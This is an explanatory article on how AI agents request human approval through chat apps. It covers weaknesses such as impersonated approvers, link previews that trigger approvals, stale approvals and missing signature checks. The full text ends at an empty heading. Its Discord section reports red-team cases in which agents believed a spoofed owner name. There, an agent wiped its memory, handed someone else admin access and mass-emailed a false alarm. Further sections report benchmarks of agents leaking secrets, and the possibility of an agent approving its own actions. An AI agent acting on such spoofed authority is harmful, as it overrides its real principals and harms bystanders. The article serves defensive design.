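# Approving AI agent actions through chat: impersonated approvers, approval fatigue and stale approvals

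## How an agent asks for approval in a chat channel

An AI agent is software in which a language model pursues a goal by operating other software, such as by editing files, running commands, sending messages or changing records. Some of these actions are hard or impossible to undo, so many agents ask a person for permission first. The request may appear in a chat application such as Slack, Microsoft Teams, Discord or Telegram, where the person presses a button or types a reply. This approval is a safeguard only if the response is genuine and comes from someone who is entitled to decide and understood the request. The agent must also run the same action the person approved, and the action must still be a good idea when it runs.

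"Agent" has no settled definition. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 deployed products, applied four tests rather than offering one. The system must make consequential decisions without continuous input from its user. It must pursue a broad goal over a chain of steps, which in practice meant at least three actions without instructions for each. It must also be able to change its surroundings and handle vague requests. Permission is worth asking for because an agent with write access can cause damage directly, whereas a chatbot's bad advice does damage only if a person follows it.

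A language model only produces output. To act, it needs tools, which are operations that a developer has described to it, such as "search the database" or "deploy a version". The model requests an operation through a tool call, a piece of structured output that names one tool and fills in its inputs. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model never executes the call itself. Another program, belonging to the developer or to Anthropic, runs it and returns the result, after which the model may request another call. Because ordinary code handles the call, that code can refuse to run it until somebody approves.

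Pausing every call for approval would bring the work to a halt. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assumes that people cannot approve each step of a long chain of actions. It recommends human decisions at set points, chosen by the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action, with fewer of them once an agent has proved reliable. Cloudflare's developer guide *Human-in-the-loop patterns* lists the usual reasons to require approval: regulation may demand a human decision, payments and deletions carry high stakes, a reviewer may catch what the model missed, and users feel more confident. Products use rough rules for when to ask. Among the agents Staufer and colleagues examined, command-line tools for programmers asked before editing files or running commands, while some browser agents asked only at steps such as logging in or paying.

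### One deployment, from proposal to execution

For example, an agent might help a team run a web service in a Slack channel with 30 members. When version 1.2.3 is ready, the agent sets out to deploy it, replacing the version that customers are using. *Human-in-the-Loop with Chat SDK and Workflow SDK* (Sabic, 2026) gives sample code for nearly this case. The code uses Chat SDK to connect a program to chat platforms and Workflow SDK to let the program pause for days and then pick up where it left off.

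The model first emits a call to the deploy tool with the input 1.2.3. A later approval is meaningful only if the call specifies the whole action, and a version number may not be enough. It may leave unclear which of the team's services to deploy, whether to deploy it to the test system or the one customers use, and whether the label 1.2.3 still points to the same code as yesterday. Something other than the person approving the call will later determine any details it leaves open.

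Software outside the model suspends the tool call that needs approval. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes how this works in the company's agent toolkit. A developer marks a tool as needing approval. When the model requests that tool, the run records an interruption instead of executing anything, and the application receives a saved state from which it can resume the same run later. Instructing the model to ask first is much weaker, because the model may misread the instruction or give other text more weight. The hold also has to cover every route to the same result. An approval step on the deploy tool protects very little if the agent can also deploy through a general command-line tool without a pause. OpenAI similarly advises putting its automatic checks next to the tool that has the effect, since checks at the edges of a workflow do not run everywhere.

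Next the software posts an approval request, a message asking a person to allow or refuse one action. In Sabic's sample it is a card with the title "Deploy v1.2.3?", a line naming whoever asked for the deployment, and two buttons, Approve and Deny. The card has to describe the call that is actually waiting. A fixed template fills in the title from the same variable that the code will pass to the deploy function, so the title always matches the action. If the model wrote the message instead, approvers would have to rely on its description of its own request. Cloudflare advises showing every argument of the call. Sabic's card does so, but only because the call has a single argument. An approver would probably also want to know what changed since the last version and whether the tests passed.

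Telegram allows 64 bytes of data in an approval button and Discord allows 100 characters, so a button typically carries only a short identifier and a reference to the waiting call. The software stores the full description of the action, and the approval depends on that stored copy remaining unchanged.

All 30 members can see the card, and any of them can click to decide the request unless the developer has arranged otherwise. Vercel, the hosting company that publishes Sabic's guide, packaged the whole approval pattern into a single function, which Sabic (2026) announced that August in *Pause workflows for approval with Chat SDK*. According to the function's documentation, Chat SDK's *Approvals*, anyone who can see the card can decide by default. The developer can limit who decides by supplying a list of approvers, which the documentation recommends for anything consequential. The list contains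 user IDs, the fixed identifiers that a platform assigns to accounts, because a display name, the name people see in the channel, can change.

The approver check that Sabic's guide suggests ends the workflow if someone not on the list clicks, so a curious colleague can close the request before the right person sees it. The packaged function instead posts a notice and keeps waiting. Neither version can detect whether an authorized approver read the card. Slack's *Agent design*, a set of recommendations for developers, warns that confirming every action trains people to click through without reading. This loss of attention from repeated requests is usually called approval fatigue.

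Slack reports the click through a callback, a web request to an address that the app's developer registered in advance. The callback includes who clicked, where, and on which element. The app must acknowledge it within three seconds or the person who clicked sees an error, so in practice the app acknowledges first and deploys afterwards. Chat SDK then sends a second web request to a one-off address belonging to the suspended workflow, with the button's identifier ("approve"), the user ID and name of the person who clicked, and the thread and message where the click happened.

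Both requests have to be authentic. Chat SDK checks Slack's signature on the first, which shows that the callback came from Slack and that nobody altered it on the way. The second request has no such signature. Its address contains a secret token, and Sabic warns that anyone who obtains the address can resume the workflow. A user ID in a raw request therefore doesn't prove who sent it, and the approver list is reliable only while the address stays secret. Chat SDK keeps the address on the server and never sends it to the chat client. For stronger guarantees, Sabic points developers to a variant that keeps the resume address private and puts their own login check in front of it.

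In the last step, the workflow checks that the button's identifier is "approve" and runs the call by passing the stored version to the deploy function. It also replaces the card's buttons with a line naming the approver, which prevents a second press. The action that runs must be the one the approver saw, and tying an approval to one exact action is called binding. Sabic's sample binds the approval to the text "v1.2.3", so the binding is only as exact as that label.

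An action's preconditions, the facts that must be true for it to be right, must also still hold when it runs. Suppose the card goes up on Monday afternoon, a colleague deploys 1.2.4 overnight to fix an urgent fault, and an approver presses the button on Tuesday morning. The click now puts the older, faulty version back, because the sample doesn't check again that no newer version is running. An approval that software still acts on after such a change is a stale approval. Sabic's basic workflow can wait indefinitely, but an optional 24-hour limit gives the request an expiry, after which it no longer counts. Cloudflare's sample for expense claims allows seven days. A time limit leaves less time for things to change, but neither of these would have expired before the Tuesday click.

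### A button and a typed "yes"

The agent could have skipped the card and written "Shall I deploy v1.2.3? Reply yes to continue." The two look much alike to people in the channel, but the software handles them very differently.

When someone presses a button of the kind described above, ordinary code compares the data it sends with an expected value. The model takes no part in the decision and learns the outcome afterwards. A typed reply enters the conversation as text, which the model interprets with the rest of the conversation. The model has to work out whether "yes, once the tests are green" is permission, whether a bare "yes" answered somebody else's question two messages earlier, and whether the person typing has any authority over deployments. It will usually get this right, but the safeguard then depends on the judgement of the model it is meant to restrain. OpenAI's procedure keeps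 approval separate from conversation by having the application resume the saved run after a decision instead of starting a new turn.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) proposes a two-part test. An approval protects an action only if someone who has taken control of the agent still cannot produce the approval, and the approval is bound to exactly the action that executes. A "yes" in the agent's own channel fails the first part, since the agent writes the question and anyone who can post there can answer it. A button can fail the second part if the agent wrote the text on the approval card, because the person approves a description that may not match the call that executes.

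How strict an approval is depends on which component turns the reply into a decision, and the appearance of the request is a poor guide to that. Slack (2025) announced notifications from agents built on Agentforce, Salesforce's agent platform, with buttons such as "Approve" and "Decline". Pressing one sends a suggested prompt to the agent, so the press counts the same as a typed sentence unless the software behind the agent adds its own check. Conversely, a typed reply can be as strict as a button if ordinary code matches it against a fixed command that includes the request number and checks the sender's user ID.

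### Why teams use chat, and how common approvals are

Vendors make most of the case for approvals in chat, and their first argument is speed. When Slack began routing approvals from Salesforce's business software into its channels, it promised that approvers would "decide faster" (Slack, 2026). *Slack Code* (Steigman and Bowman, 2026), the announcement of Slack's workspace for programming with agents, also advertises fast approval of high-stakes changes inside the channel. Neither source includes measurements of how long approvals take there or elsewhere. The claim is still plausible because a message reaches people who are already in the application and spares them a separate login, but approvers who decide faster may also read less.

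Sabic lists Slack, Teams, Discord, Google Chat, Telegram, WhatsApp and Messenger as platforms where the same approval card works, with some limits on size. Posting a request in a shared channel also lets whoever is available respond, which helps when the usual approver is asleep. Because everyone else in the channel sees the request too, the agent needs a list of people allowed to approve it.

The third attraction is that colleagues can see a record of what the agent asked to do and who allowed it. Steigman and Bowman compare a finished channel to an audit log, which is somewhat generous because the messages can be changed or deleted. An app can rewrite its own earlier messages with the same mechanism it uses to replace the buttons with an outcome line, and people with the right permissions can delete them. Cloudflare recommends that developers also record each decision in their own database.

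Since August 2026, a Slack team can mention a coding agent and have it open a "code channel" for a single task, where everyone sees the code changes and previews. According to Salesforce, Slack's parent company, anyone in the channel can pause or stop the agent, but a person must approve the final changes before they reach the live system. Letting anyone stop the agent is sensible because a mistaken stop usually does little harm. Slack's tool for automating routine processes now also adds a review step after any step that uses AI. Slack describes it as an editable draft that someone must approve before the content moves to other software. According to Slack's help pages, the default reviewer is the person whose account is connected to that step, so the person responsible for the result also decides whether to approve it.

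Approval steps are now common in agent systems, in chat or elsewhere. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reviewed the public documentation of 21 production agent systems as of April 2026. Fifteen of them (71%) asked for approval during operation, 16 let users set boundaries in advance, such as which folders an agent may touch, and 14 accepted written rules. None relied on a model to judge whether each action matched the user's request. Wang and colleagues interpret this convergence as a sign that human decisions are more reliable than automated ones, but it could equally mean that approval prompts are easy to build and move responsibility onto the user.

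Their count covers systems that offer such a step in any channel. It does not measure how often the step is triggered or how many people leave it on. Many agents run without one. In data ending in December 2025, Staufer and colleagues found two browser agents that gave the user no way to step in once a task had begun. They also found six business platforms whose deployed agents often ran from a trigger, such as a new email, to the end of the task with no person involved.

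## n8n: approval links, link previews and signed clicks

In the deployment example, Slack reported the click and the software checked Slack's signature on the report. Other products put an ordinary web link in the approval message. In the simplest version, anything that opens the link counts as the approver, because the software accepts an unauthenticated callback, a request with no evidence of who or what sent it. n8n, an open-source automation tool, has used both designs.

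Users build n8n workflows by joining nodes, each of which does one job, such as reading a spreadsheet, calling a language model or posting to Slack. According to n8n's *Changelog*, they have also been able to build agents in n8n since September 2026. They can connect an agent to Slack, Telegram, Discord or the project tracker Linear, and mark sensitive tools that the agent needs approval to use. n8n workflows could pause for human approval well before then.

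### Links that approved themselves

The simplest way to pause an n8n workflow is the Wait node. When a workflow reaches it, n8n stores the run in a database and generates a URL. The run continues when something calls that URL, so a workflow can post it in a chat channel and wait for somebody to click. n8n's *Wait* page describes several ways to protect the URL, including a password and a list of permitted IP addresses, but protection can also be set to "None".

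A user running version 0.202.1 tried this with Slack and described the result in a forum thread, *Don't understand Wait or Respond to Webhook documentation*. The workflow posted the link and went straight on to its next step, a message announcing that it had finished. When the user clicked the link, n8n showed a message that the run was already complete. The user suspected that Slack had opened the link first. To test this, the user sent the message through Microsoft Teams instead, and the problem went away. Turning off "Unfurl Links" in n8n's Slack node then fixed it in Slack too.

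Slack calls link previews "unfurling". When a message contains a link, Slack's servers fetch the page to show its title and a summary under the message. This is normally harmless, because by convention web software changes something only when a visitor submits a form or presses a button. But n8n's link resumed the workflow as soon as anything opened it, without checking whether the visitor was a person making a decision.

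n8n also has an operation made for approvals, which sends a message with one link to approve and another to decline. Until March 2025 the operation had the same fault. Both links led to the same place and differed in a value at the end of the address, which n8n read as the decision. A previewer could therefore refuse an action as easily as approve it, depending on which link it fetched first.

An n8n developer, michael-radency (2025), made the fix in *Do not trigger sendAndWait response on bot visit*, which was linked to a ticket about approvals in Google Chat. n8n merged it on 11 March 2025 and released it six days later in version 1.84.0. The merged code uses a library to compare a visitor's "user-agent", the text that identifies a program to a website, with those of known bots. If it finds a match, n8n returns an empty page and keeps waiting. The accompanying test imitates Google's web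 crawler opening the Decline link and confirms that nothing happens.

This works against previewers that identify themselves as bots, and chat platforms have little reason to disguise theirs. It fails against programs that present themselves as ordinary browsers, as some security scanners do when they open links in incoming email. The same n8n function already had a more reliable method. When a workflow needs a typed answer instead of a yes or no, opening the link only displays a form, which a previewer can fetch without answering. Using a form for approvals would have required another click from every approver, which may be why n8n filtered out bots instead.

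The filter covers n8n's approval operation. On the general Wait node, "Ignore Bots" is a separate option, so workflow builders need to know that link previews are a problem before they would think to turn it on.

When the Wait node was new, davidbamboo pointed out in *Wait Node Security* that a stranger could guess its addresses, because they contained nothing more secret than the run number and runs are numbered in order. n8n replied that builders could turn on authentication or add a random ending to the address. davidbamboo objected that an address that can trigger privileged actions should be hard to guess by default.

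### The same reports at Activepieces

Users of Activepieces, another automation tool, had much the same problem. A user called nadda posted approve and deny links to Slack, and the workflow passed its approval step with the answer "true" before anyone had clicked either. The workflow had waited properly during testing and failed only after publication. Staff could not reproduce the fault at first, but later found that including both links in a Slack message triggered one of them. They promised a fix in the next release and, in the meantime, suggested Activepieces' own Slack step for requesting approval from a user.

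JoshML, in *Approval Link piece does not wait for approval*, described the same pattern: links sent to Slack, instant approval in live runs and correct behaviour in tests. This time staff gave a different explanation, that the workflow had two approval steps and the first approval link to be opened let a waiting step through. That may well be true, but it doesn't explain who or what opened a link when JoshML had not, and a link preview is the obvious candidate.

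In *Error in Todo, automatic aproval of Todo, when sending data to Slack*, Bram reports that trying to turn off link previews did not stop the automatic approvals. This is only weak evidence against the preview explanation. Bram added the setting to a block inside the message, but Slack expects it on the whole message, so the previews may have continued.

In *Microsoft Teams "Request Approval from a User" auto-approves*, Adriell reports a later case in which an approval step that should wait for a named person returned "approved" although nobody had touched the message. Staff replied that the step does wait for a response and asked for more details, but the cause is unknown.

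None of these users reported any damage. They noticed the problem because they were watching a workflow they had just built and knew they had not clicked. It would have been much harder to notice afterwards, because an n8n link records a decision and a time but not who clicked. An approval by a preview server looks the same in the output as one by the head of finance.

### A signed link and a signed click

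n8n now has two designs for approvals in Slack, which n8n's *Approvals* page compares. The default is still a link that opens an n8n page in the browser. The link now carries a signature, a code that lets n8n detect any change to the address. Nobody can turn a Decline link into an Approve link, and guessing the number of a run is no longer enough.

n8n creates this signature when it writes the message, before anyone has clicked, so it can't contain any information about the person who eventually will. Anyone with the link can respond, including someone outside the channel who received it from a member. n8n has no way to tell who did. Signing doesn't solve the preview problem either, because a preview server fetches the link exactly as n8n wrote it and its signature is valid.

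The newer design uses Slack's own buttons, so the approver clicks once and no browser page opens. Slack sends n8n a signed callback that includes the clicker's user ID, and n8n compares the ID with the approver list. Someone who isn't on the list gets a private note, and the workflow keeps waiting. When an approver responds, n8n records their ID, name and username, the channel and the message, and their email address if the Slack app has permission to look it up. By default it then replaces the buttons with a line giving the decision and the approver's name. With links the buttons remain clickable, but in both designs only the first decision counts.

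All workflows on an n8n installation receive Slack clicks at one shared address. n8n rejects any callback without a valid signature from Slack, so this address doesn't need to be secret, unlike the one-off resume address in Sabic's deployment sample.

The button feature is still in preview. n8n advises against relying on it in production and is introducing it gradually, so some installations don't have it yet. No *Changelog* entry from mid-July to 27 October 2026 announces a general release. Where the feature is available, a builder has to turn on "Capture Who Responded", and existing workflows otherwise continue to send links. Requests for typed answers or completed forms always use links. Most n8n approvals in Slack are therefore probably still decided by whoever opens the link.

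### What Slack's signature shows

Slack gives each app a signing secret, a random string that only Slack and the app's developer should have. Each callback carries a timestamp and a signature as well as the body, the part that describes the click. Slack describes how the app should check it:

1. The app takes the body exactly as it arrived, before any other code has interpreted it. Converting the text into data and back can change the spacing or the order of the fields, and the signature would then no longer match.
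2. The app reads the timestamp and ignores the request if it differs from the app's own clock by more than five minutes.
3. The app joins the version label "v0", the timestamp and the body into one string, separated by colons.
4. The app computes a code from that string and the signing secret using HMAC-SHA256, and puts "v0=" in front of it.
5. The app compares the result with the signature that Slack sent, and accepts the request only if they match.

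In short:

`signature = "v0=" + HMAC-SHA256(signing secret, "v0:" + timestamp + ":" + body)`

SHA-256 is a hash function, which turns text of any length into 64 hexadecimal characters. Changing a single character of the text produces a completely different result. HMAC is a standard way to mix a secret key into the hash, so that a person without the key can't compute the right code for their own text. The sample request in Slack's instructions comes from a user with the ID U2CERLKJA. If somebody changed that ID in transit, the app's calculation would no longer match the signature.

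The time limit protects against replay, where someone captures a genuine request and sends it again later. The timestamp is part of the signed text, so nobody can make an old request look new by changing the time. A copy sent within five minutes would still pass, but it would have no effect because n8n keeps the first decision. For the last step, Slack recommends a comparison function made for the purpose, because an ordinary comparison stops at the first character that differs, and the tiny differences in timing can help someone work out the correct code.

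A valid signature shows that the request came from Slack, or at least from somebody who has the signing secret, and that the body is unchanged. The body contains the user ID, so the app can rely on the ID as far as it relies on Slack. The signature doesn't show whether this person may approve deployments or who was using the account. According to Chat SDK, its check of the platform's signature ensures that the ID it returns is the person who clicked, but the ID identifies only the account.

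Slack also supports mutual TLS, in which the developer's server checks Slack's certificate when the connection opens. This confirms the same thing, that Slack is the sender, without a check in the app's code.

Discord signs clicks with a private Ed25519 key, and the app checks the signature with a matching public key that can't create new signatures. A leak from the app's side therefore doesn't let anyone forge clicks, whereas a leaked Slack signing secret does. Discord also tests whether apps check signatures by routinely sending callbacks with deliberately invalid ones. If an app fails, Discord removes its callback address and alerts the developer. Apps don't need a public address, since by default they receive clicks over a connection they open to Discord.

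Telegram's protection is weaker. The developer can set an optional secret token of up to 256 characters, which Telegram includes in a header of every callback. The token is the same for every message, so it can't reveal an altered or resent one. Slack once used a similar fixed token and now strongly recommends the signing secret instead. A Telegram bot can also fetch its updates from Telegram's servers, which leaves no address for a stranger to call. Telegram gives every account a fixed numeric ID, so an approver list is possible there too.

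### Checks that n8n left out

A signature is useful only if the receiving software checks it, and several of n8n's own trigger nodes, which start a workflow when another service reports an event, did not. OSV's *CVE-2026-21894* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, concerns the trigger for the payment company Stripe. In versions from 0.150.0 until 2.2.2, n8n did not verify Stripe's signature, so a forged report of an event could start a workflow. GitLab's *GHSA-mqpr-49jj-32rc* (2026) describes the same omission in the trigger for GitHub, which hosts software code, and *CVE-2026-56360* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes it in the trigger for the customer-support service Zendesk. n8n had the information it needed to verify these reports, but it did not compute the expected signature and compare it with the one it received.

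None of the three flaws directly affected an approval. But if a false report starts a workflow that then asks for approval, the request will contain false details, and a genuine approver may accept them. A routine test like Discord's would probably have exposed the gap much earlier.

Two other flaws in 2026 did affect paused workflows. n8n can put a chat window on a web page, and a message typed there can resume a run that is waiting for one. GitLab's *CVE-2026-42228* (2026) reports that n8n did not check whether a visitor to the chat was entitled to the waiting run, so a stranger could see the question meant for the legitimate user and answer it. In September, Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-86077* (2026) reported a narrower flaw, in which the chat route accepted a paused run's token without checking that the paused step takes chat messages. Someone who had filled in a form anonymously and received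 the token could use it to release an approval step. n8n fixed the second flaw, which is classed as missing authorization and scored 6.3 out of 10 for severity, in versions 2.37.7 and 2.38.2.

Even a perfect check on the Slack button would not have prevented the September flaw, because the chat route led to the same paused step. An approver list on the button controls only who can press it, so approvals also need a check at the point where the workflow resumes, whichever route the response came by.

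### An empty approver list

Even when n8n has verified Slack's signature on the click and the user ID is genuine, it still has to check the approver list to determine whether that user may decide. If the builder has left the list empty, anyone who can see the message can approve or decline, which in a channel means every member.

n8n treats its two security settings in opposite ways when they are blank. Without the signing secret, the buttons appear but no click resumes the workflow. Without an approver list, every click does. The builder will discover a missing secret in the first test, because the button won't work. Nothing draws attention to a missing list, since the builder's own click works perfectly and so would everybody else's.

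The default, which lets anyone who can see the message approve the request, can work in a direct message to one manager or in a small private channel. n8n recommends direct messages and private channels for sensitive requests, because an approver list restricts who can respond but not who can read. But a channel's membership changes as people invite colleagues to follow a project, and they are rarely thinking about who can authorize a payment. With a list of user IDs, someone has to choose the approvers deliberately.

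n8n also lets a builder fill the list with an expression, so that a workflow can, for example, look up the manager of the person who made a request. That is a sensible arrangement, but it raises the question of what happens when the lookup finds nobody. If n8n handles that result like a list left blank, a failed lookup would open the approval to the entire channel. A safer workflow would stop at that point and report the error.

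Chat SDK has the same default as n8n. When someone who isn't on the list tries to respond, Chat SDK posts a notice in the thread, while n8n's notice is private. The public notice has the small advantage of telling the real approvers that someone else tried. Developers can also connect the buttons on Chat SDK's card to an address they manage, in which case they write the checks behind it themselves. Slack's review step for AI output has a single default reviewer, which shows that a restrictive default is practical. Even a complete list has no effect on a path where the software skips it, as happened in the agent program OpenClaw.

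Elastic, which makes search and security-monitoring software, still uses links for its Slack approvals. Its *waitForApproval* page describes a step that pauses a workflow until a person answers yes or no. People can answer in Kibana, Elastic's own interface, or through one-click links in Slack that work without signing in. Elastic describes the links as public and short-lived, and warns against using them for workflows that are destructive, affect production systems or are hard to reverse. These outside responses are on by default, but administrators can turn them off.

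The warning is a good one, but an example further down the same page fits poorly with it. In the example, a workflow asks in Slack for permission to isolate a computer after a security alert. Isolation usually means cutting the machine off from the network, which can be undone but certainly affects production if the machine is a server that customers depend on. A developer who copies the example gets a public link guarding the kind of action that Elastic says such links should not guard.

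The products also handle a missing response differently. Elastic's step fails if nobody responds within 24 hours, unless the builder sets another limit, so the isolation would not go ahead. Chat SDK has no time limit by default and reports a timeout separately from a decision. n8n's general Wait node resumes the workflow when its time limit runs out, which is reasonable if the node is only there to add a delay. If a workflow uses the node to wait for approval, the next step has to check that someone actually said yes, or the action will go ahead without approval.

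A refusal needs a similar check in Elastic. Declining completes the step successfully with the value "false" and does not cancel the workflow. The next action still runs unless the builder has added a condition that reads the value.

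## Discord agents and Okta: whose account is behind the approval

A signature check and an approver list can establish that a particular chat account pressed the button. The approval may still come from the wrong person if the software has linked the account to the wrong employee or somebody else is using it. If a language model decides who is speaking, an impostor may not need the right account.

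### An agent that knew its owner by name

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, gave six AI agents a virtual computer each and invited researchers to try to break them, which twenty did over two weeks in February 2026. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to chat channels, tools and a memory kept in files. They could run any command on their machines and edit any file in their workspace, including their own instructions. People mostly reached them through private Discord servers. Each agent had an owner, who had set it up and controlled it, but other people on the server could also write to it.

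The agents had no approval step. They acted on typed instructions, so the owner's authority depended on the agent identifying who was typing, as it would if the owner approved actions by typing "yes".

In the study's eighth case, a researcher kept asking an agent called Ash for sensitive information about other users. Ash refused and said such requests should go to its owner, Chris. The researcher changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and asked again in the same channel. Ash refused again because the researcher's user ID had not changed.

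The researcher then opened a new private channel with Ash, still under the name "Chris", and this time the agent treated them as its owner. It began preparing to shut down the system. On request, it wiped the files that held its memory, tool settings, character description and records of people. It also took on a new name and new instructions that gave someone else administrative access. Bau Lab's *How Three Bots Built Their Inner Lives* (2026), an analysis of the files the agents wrote, documents two complete rewrites of Ash's long-term memory in that session, ten minutes apart. After the second, the agent still went by "Amber", and it became Ash again only in a separate recovery session.

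Ash had caught the first attempt because the channel's history showed that the user ID belonged to someone it had already turned away. The new channel had no history, so the model could judge only by a familiar name and a plausible tone. Shapira and colleagues point out that OpenClaw names the owner in the model's instructions but gives the model no way to verify that a message comes from that person.

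A record of suspicious people that carried over between channels would probably have stopped this researcher, but it would not have stopped a stranger who used the name "Chris" from the first message. The agent needed to compare the sender's user ID with a stored ID for the owner on every message in every channel.

Shapira and colleagues suggest adding the owner's ID to the agent's instructions, which they call a partial mitigation. The model would then have a fixed ID to check senders against, but the check would still depend on the model. In this study the agent could also edit its own instructions, and the impostor had persuaded it to do so. Ordinary code can make the same comparison before a privileged tool runs, as n8n does with its approver list, and the owner's ID can be stored where the agent can't change it. A Discord ID works only on Discord, though. Ash also answered email, where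 it would have needed another way to recognize Chris.

The weakness remained after the two weeks. The logs published with *Agents of Chaos* date the first attack to 10 February. On 19 February, Natalie Shapira impersonated Chris in the same way, invented an emergency about a dangerous man, and told Ash to warn as many people as possible. Ash emailed everyone on its contact list and others, and within minutes several participants were asking about the message. Restoring an agent's files, which is possible after an attack like the first, can't take back emails that people have already read.

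None of this shows how often an agent would make the mistake, because Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures exist and did not estimate rates. Several researchers tried to impersonate an owner and failed before one succeeded, and the team did not document every failure, so the number of attempts is unknown. The agent that was fooled ran on Kimi K2.5. Still, one success is enough to rule out a display name as proof of identity, since a real attacker could also keep trying.

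Other experiments from 2026 include counts, though for somewhat different situations. *ClawSafety* (2026) tested agents with planted fake secrets and emails that tried to extract them. When the sender's name matched a colleague named in the agent's workspace, the agent leaked all 40 secrets. When the workspace listed only role titles, such as "the incident commander", it leaked 19. The 40 secrets came from only eight test cases, so the exact figures don't mean much, but the difference fits what happened to Ash. *ClawSafety* describes the agent's behavior as identity verification, but the agent only matched the sender's name to one in its workspace.

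In *LivePI* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on agents, every model followed harmful instructions from another member of a group chat in all 15 cases. The agent software was partly at fault because it passed each member's message to the model with the same label as messages from the agent's own user.

*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) reports a test of 45 models, each with the same false claim of authority in its stored memory. Some models hardly reacted, while in others the claim raised the rate of unauthorized actions by 88 percentage points or more. In a smaller test, a user asked for a deletion that the agent's instructions prohibited, and a note in memory claimed that the agent temporarily had extra permissions. GPT-4.1-mini attempted the deletion in all 50 trials, GPT-5.1 in three and GPT-5.5 in none. The newer models did better in this test, but in those described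 in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026), recent models still usually treated an attacker's inserted text as if the real user had sent it.

With results this uneven, a team can't know in advance how its own agent will react to a false name.

### When Teams showed the wrong name

People also rely on names, and they trust the chat application to show the right one. *Exploiting Microsoft Teams* (Charikov and Vanunu, 2025) describes four flaws that broke this trust and that both outside guests and employees could have used. Charikov and Vanunu, who work at the security company Check Point, reported the flaws to Microsoft in March 2024.

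Two of the flaws, one in notifications and one in calls, arose because Teams displayed a name supplied by the sender's software without checking it against the sender's account. A third let one person in a private chat change the name at the top of the conversation, because Teams applied a renaming feature meant for group chats. The fourth let a sender edit a sent message without the usual "Edited" label appearing.

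Microsoft fixed the silent edits in May 2024, the private chat names in July and the notifications in September, but it didn't fix the caller names until October 2025, 19 months after the report. Users don't have to do anything. Charikov and Vanunu describe possible attacks and don't report any actual ones. Their research covers Teams, so it doesn't show whether Slack has similar flaws.

All four flaws changed what people saw. An approver list that compares account identifiers would probably have worked as usual, because it ignores displayed names. The approver is easier to mislead than the software. If a request to approve a large payment is followed by a message that appears to come from the finance director, asking for it to go through quickly, the approver may press the real button from their own account, and every check on their identity will pass. The silent edits matter most to teams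 that use a chat thread as their record of what someone agreed to, since the text above a typed "yes" could have changed afterwards.

### The right account in the wrong hands

Another case in *Agents of Chaos* shows how easily agents can mistake an account for its owner. A researcher emailed two agents, Doug and Mira, falsely claiming to be their owner, Andy, and to have lost his Discord and email accounts to an impostor. Both agents refused to cooperate, but they settled the matter by asking Andy's Discord account, which replied "I am still me, your creator", the same answer a thief would have given. The agents then agreed with each other that they had handled it well, but this did not verify Andy's identity, because both were relying on the same account.

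They also turned down every other proof the researcher offered, including a photograph. Doug rightly objected that the researcher controlled all of these proofs. But an owner who really had lost an account could not have convinced the agents either. Shapira and colleagues attribute this to the agents' lack of any trusted contact outside the platforms that might be compromised.

Companies usually have such an outside reference in their own login system. Okta sells one, and its Access Requests product lets employees request access to an application and lets approvers grant it from Slack or Teams. The requests come from people rather than agents, but approval works much the same way. According to Okta's *Considerations and best practices for integrating Slack and Microsoft Teams*, a decision made in chat relies on the chat application's session, the period during which the application treats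 someone as logged in, and not on Okta's own session.

Okta warns that chat applications often have looser login rules, so an approval given there may not meet the company's usual standard. A company might require a fresh login and a security key to open the payroll system, while Slack stays logged in on employees' phones for weeks. Anyone who picks up an unlocked phone can then approve a request, and Slack will sign the click and report the account owner's user ID.

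Okta's main advice is to make people log in to Slack and Teams more often. It also recommends strong login rules on critical applications, so that someone who gains access through a fraudulent approval still has to get past them. This second defense helps much less with AI agents, because an agent normally carries out a deployment or payment as soon as someone approves it, with no login in between.

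Teleport, which controls access to servers and databases, warns in *Run the Slack Access Request Plugin with Native Reviews* that enabling approvals inside Slack makes a system less secure. These approvals skip Teleport's login and any multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code or a security key), so a compromised Slack account is enough to approve a request. For security-critical systems, Teleport recommends its regular plugin, which announces the request in Slack but requires the reviewer to log in to Teleport to decide.

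### Matching a chat account to an employee

Okta has to use the email address to connect the Slack account used for the click to an employee's Okta account. Okta's *Integrate Slack* requires both accounts to have the same email address.

An email address in a chat profile is easier to change than a user ID. Okta warns that users who can edit this address might impersonate a colleague and gain access they shouldn't have. Software that relies on the address doesn't check that whoever controls the chat account also controls the company account. This is similar to what went wrong with Ash, where the software also treated a changeable label as a fixed identity.

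Okta's remedy is for administrators to copy addresses from one trusted source, such as the company's personnel system, and prevent users from editing their own. This works as long as those settings stay in place.

Other vendors make the user prove the connection once. BeyondTrust's *Entitle for Slack*, a guide to another access-request product, describes a login each user must complete from Slack. Customers can't turn it off, because a Slack workspace may contain unverified email addresses. Veza's *Slack App Notifications* describes a similar step for access reviews. Veza finds the reviewer by email, but a reviewer it hasn't yet linked gets a "Connect" button. Later messages include buttons to approve or deny only after the reviewer has logged in to Veza. Teleport can match reviewers by email or by a Slack user ID stored in their Teleport record, and describes the user ID as the stronger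 method.

When Entitle sends a request to a Slack channel, any member of the channel can approve or decline it, as in n8n when the approver list is empty. That includes people who have an Entitle account but no permission to view the request. Entitle blocks them from opening its details but still lets them approve it.

### Approving your own request

Okta doesn't let people approve their own requests, so an intruder who takes over one account can't use it both to request access and to grant it. The one exception is that a person individually assigned as the approver can approve their own requests. This avoids a deadlock when nobody else can decide, but it applies to the accounts most useful to an intruder. The rule also compares accounts rather than people, so it doesn't stop someone who controls both the requester's account and the approver's.

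With AI agents, it is harder to say who the requester is. The person who asks an agent to deploy a new version may well be on the approver list for deployments, so the list alone doesn't ensure that a second person reviews the request. If a company wants that, the software has to record who gave the agent the task and stop that person from approving it.

The agent may also be able to approve its own requests. A browser agent working in its user's logged-in session could press the button, and the callback would carry the user's ID. Vivek Vuppala, who develops AI products for companies, argues in Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* that a record of approval means nothing if the agent can click its own button. Vuppala accepts a signed-in session for routine requests but says confirming riskier ones should require something the agent can't produce,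 such as a passkey or a biometric check.

### Administrator approvals

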